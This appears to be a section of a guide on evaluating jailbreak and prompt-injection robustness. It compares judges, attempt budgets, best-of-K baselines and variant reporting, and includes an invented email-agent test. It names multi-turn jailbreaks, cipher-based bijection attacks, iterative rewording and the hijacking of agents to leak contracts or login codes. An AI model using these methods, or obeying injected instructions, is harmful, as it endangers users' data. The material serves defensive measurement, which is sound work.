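*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five jailbreak methods that work towards a harmful request over several messages. It used 159 requests from HarmBench. It first ran each method with the settings and judge from that method's original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges per request. It then cut the limit to 10 exchanges without restarts, and also tried counting only successes that three different judges all accepted. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an old model.

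| Method | Original settings and judge | 10 exchanges | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first, and FITD from third to last. The judges account for nearly all of FITD's drop, while ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget. Crescendo's rise with fewer exchanges is probably due to chance, since the margin of error with 159 requests is about seven percentage points.

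Requiring three judges to agree doesn't prove that an attack worked, and one judge that misses real successes lowers every success rate. The stopping rule also complicates the comparison. If an attack stops when its own judge reports a success, a lenient judge may stop it at an answer that the other judges reject. With a stricter judge, the same attack might have continued and found an answer they accept.

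Nguyen and colleagues found another reversal in their tests with 50 AdvBench requests. Against Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 32% for a science-fiction template. The template had one try, while the rewording attack ran five searches of up to five rounds each. When the template had five tries and the rewording attack had one search, the template succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewording attack on 16%. Cutting the rewording attack to one search also removed four of its five starting points, so the number of tries may not fully explain the reversal.

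Repeating a request unchanged can also work. None of the 50 unchanged requests succeeded when Llama 2 gave one reply to each. When it gave 100 replies to each, an LLM judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. Under that judge, none of the eight attacks did better than 30% against the same model, although each had at most 25 replies to choose from.

Chouldechova and colleagues got a similar result with 160 plain requests, each sent 50 times to a version of Llama 2 at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study they were re-examining, the best jailbreak scored 88% with about as many tries, and most others scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. Even so, anyone who reports the best of K tries for a jailbreak should also report the best of K tries for the plain request.

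More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent. With 50 tries per goal, it would report a success for about 39.5% of goals even if every attack failed. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with 100 replies per request, keyword matching reported success for every request, twice the LLM judge's rate. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated a success rate of 42%.

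*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as reached only if every try succeeds, while the usual rule requires just one success. With ten independent tries, an attack that works half the time would reach 99.9% of goals under the usual rule and 0.1% under the stricter one. The stricter rule shows which attacks work reliably. Publishing the number of successes for each goal lets readers calculate both rates.

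### Choosing a judge and checking it

Judges differ in more than strictness, so changing the judge can change how attacks rank as well as how high they score. When an LLM judge replaced keyword matching, Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack fell from first of eight to last. No judge was always the strictest. A trained classifier gave the translations 62.7% and the LLM judge gave them 2.7%, but the classifier gave the science-fiction template zero and the LLM judge gave it 37.3%.

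*Escaping Alignment* (2026) compares two judges on the same 12 million replies from a small Qwen model. One judge counted 4.4% of the replies as successes and the other 0.3%. Both judges accepted only 0.12% of the replies, so the lenient judge rejected more than half of those that the strict one accepted. The choice of judge mattered much less for the per-goal rate, which is the share of requests with at least one success, because each of the 400 requests had 30,000 replies. The strict judge found at least one success for all but two requests.

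Human labels can help with the choice of judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common judges on two sets of labelled replies. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate on both, at 92.3% and 95.2%. StrongREJECT's scoring instructions came second and HarmBench's classifier third. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time on the second set, but only 64.7% of the replies it called successes really were. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set because the same researchers produced both, but it had no such link to the second.

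Whichever judge a tester picks, it is best to guide the attack with a different one, because a search may learn to exploit the errors of the judge that guides it. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a fast scorer steers the attack, then five models from different companies judge each apparent success, and at least four have to agree. This removes many false successes but can't recover a real one that the fast scorer missed. The researchers keep every verdict, so they can later apply a different rule without running the judges again.

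For agents, the judge needs a record of what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *LivePI* (2026) gives its judge the full record of a run and has it decide whether the agent started to follow the attacker's instructions and whether the harm happened. It tells the judge not to count an attack as successful just because the planted text appears in the record. Without that rule, an assistant that quoted a malicious email to warn its user could count as hijacked.

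A tester can use the judge's measured true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) to correct an ASR. The estimated true rate is

(ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%, a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 14% corrects to (14 − 2) / (95 − 2) = 12.9%. The same correction turns a measured ASR of 0.5% into a negative rate, which suggests that the tester measured the FPR on replies unlike these. When the ASR is that low, reading every reported success is easier than correcting the rate.

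The judges' error rates also need checking for each system and each kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mislabelled a safe pattern in Claude 2.1's responses as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

### Reporting the spread across settings

Many attacks have settings, such as the choice of template or the number of rounds, and researchers often publish only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose publishing the ASR for every setting tested, along with two summary figures. The first is the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM),

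VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

which is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The second is Union Coverage, the share of goals reached under at least one setting.

Two attacks were tested on 100 HarmBench requests. In PAIR, an attacker model revises its own prompts. Bijection learning teaches the target model a cipher, then sends the request in that cipher.

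| Attack and target | Settings | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A developer who saw only the 17% for Llama would miss more than half of the requests that some setting could reach.

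Maple and colleagues point out that different settings succeed on different requests, so an attacker who tries several will reach more goals than one who uses only the best. This is their reply to the objection that attackers will use the best setting, so only its ASR matters. They agree that the best ASR should be reported. To address concerns about cost, they ask only for results from settings that researchers have already run.

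More seriously, both summary figures depend on which settings the researchers include. In bijection learning's best setting on Mistral, the cipher leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the model was answering requests in plain text. Across the six settings of this kind, the mean is about 66% and the VSM only 0.19. Adding the other 30 settings, most of which rarely worked, raises the VSM to 0.80. Union Coverage also rises because each setting adds another try, so a fairer comparison would give the best setting 36 tries too. The full list of ASRs is therefore more useful than either summary figure, and it also shows that bijection learning did best on Mistral when the requests were not encoded.

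### The procedure

A test that uses several sources can follow these steps:

1. Name the attacker and the decision. A fan with ten minutes and a thief with a month call for different tests.
2. Choose sources that resemble each attacker, using the table below as a starting point.
3. Fix the definition of success, the judge, the number of attempts and the stopping rule, and use them for every source.
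4. Look for copies across all the sources together, merge them, and group the remaining attacks into families.
5. Run the attacks and calculate the success rate for each family and each source, with margins of error based on the effective sample size.
6. Have live attackers try for the same goals under the same rules.
7. Report each result separately.

| Decision | Main source | What to compare | What to add |
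|---|---|---|---|
| Has an update weakened the system? (regression test) | Framework probes, saved and rerun unchanged | Each probe's success rate before and after | Attacks that have worked on this system before |
| Which model is more robust? | A curated set, or replayed attacks that nobody developed on either model | Rates by task and source, with equal attempts | Live attacks on the finalists, and the share of ordinary tasks each completes |
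| Which detector should we use? | Ordinary inputs from our own system, then several dissimilar attack sets | False alarms first, then detection at a fixed threshold | A leave-one-dataset-out test if we train it ourselves, and adaptive attacks |
| Is the system ready for release? | Live testers, both people and programs | Harmful goals reached within a realistic number of attempts | Replayed attacks, to catch what the testers missed |

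The definition of success has to stay the same across sources, but the software used to judge it can vary. A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but it can't easily tell whether a summary is misleading. Each judge's errors need a separate check.

### An email agent

Suppose a company has built an agent that reads, summarises and sends email. The company writes ten scenarios, each with something an attacker might want, such as a copy of a contract or a login code. It gives every source 200 attempts per scenario and repeats some attacks where a source has too few. Live testers stop at their first success, so they may use fewer attempts. All the numbers are invented.

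| Source | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Framework probes | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 1 of 10 |
| Curated set | 160 of 2,000 (8%) | 3 of 10 |
| Replayed competition attacks | 280 of 2,000 (14%) | 4 of 10 |
| Live testers | Not comparable, because they stopped at the first success | 6 of 10 |

The 0.5% success rate supports the claim that well-known templates rarely work on this agent, and it is a useful baseline for the next update. The company should read the ten successful attacks, because they all come from one scenario and may share a single template that is easy to block. But the 0.5% is weak evidence of how the agent would handle attackers who write something new.

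The company can use the 8% to compare this agent with one built on another model, if it runs both under these rules. A score of 10% for the other agent would be only weak evidence of a difference, because all 160 successes come from three scenarios and the effective sample size is therefore far below 2,000.

Attacks that people wrote for other models had a 14% success rate on this one, so an attacker could copy them and succeed without experimenting on the agent. In the four scenarios where any of them worked, the success rate was 35%, which is the more relevant figure for a company whose customers mostly use the agent for those tasks. Nobody revised the attacks after they failed, so 14% is not an upper limit.

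The live result is the most relevant to the release decision. These testers made the agent do six of the ten harmful things within 200 tries. Six out of ten is a very imprecise estimate of a general rate, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 83%. The company also chose the scenarios itself, so knowing which six harmful things the agent did is more informative than the percentage.

The harm in each scenario matters too. CAISI made this point about its five hijacking tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. A low success rate on the ransom task might still justify delaying a release.

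Averaging the four percentages gives 20.6%, but this figure does not describe any attacker. It mixes shares of attempts with a share of scenarios, and it depends on how many sources the company used. Adding a second framework that also scored 0.5% would lower the average to 16.6% without making the agent any safer.

Real results can differ even more. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. An average of 39% would be far from the measured rate in either setting.

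If the company needs a single figure, it could report the number of scenarios in which an attack from any source succeeded. Suppose the replayed attacks worked in one scenario where the live testers failed, and the other sources added nothing new. The total would be 7 of 10 scenarios, with up to 800 attempts in each. Unlike the average, this figure can't fall when the company adds a source of weak attacks.

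These results don't support letting the agent send email on its own. The company might release a version that asks the user to approve every message to a new address, after the live testers have attacked that version too.

### What a report has to state

Readers can judge an attack set only if the report explains where the attacks came from and how the test used them. This checklist is based partly on the records that Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping, and its examples continue the invented replay test.

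| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The attacker and the decision | A stranger who can email the user, for a release decision |
| Who wrote the attacks, when, and against which models | Contestants, in spring 2026, against eight models |
| How someone selected them | Each worked at least twice on its source model |
| Copies and families | 310 near-copies merged, leaving 45 families |
| Who may have seen them | The model's developer received a third of them before training ended |
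| The system tested | Model version, system prompt, temperature, tools, and filters switched on |
| What counts as success | The agent sent information that the user had not asked it to send |
| The judge and its errors | An LLM that caught 95% of successes and wrongly flagged 2% of failures, based on 400 hand-labelled runs |
| Attempts and stopping rule | 200 per scenario, with no early stopping |
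| Runs left out | 37 crashed, and the testers replaced them |
| Results in detail | Successes and attempts for each scenario, family and source model, with margins of error |
| A baseline | Last year's agent under the same rules |
| Ordinary work | The agent completed 91% of its tasks when nobody attacked it |

Excluded runs are easy to overlook, and counting crashed runs as resisted attacks makes the attack success rate too low. *MetaPI* (2026) therefore records exclusions separately. It also stores each result under a key built from the attack, the defence, the models, the system prompt and the number of steps allowed, which helps keep testers from mixing results from different settings.

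A tester can provide nearly all of this without publishing the attacks. If the set is private, an outside reviewer can check a sample of the texts and verdicts, and the tester can name the reviewer in the report and include the number of errors the reviewer found.
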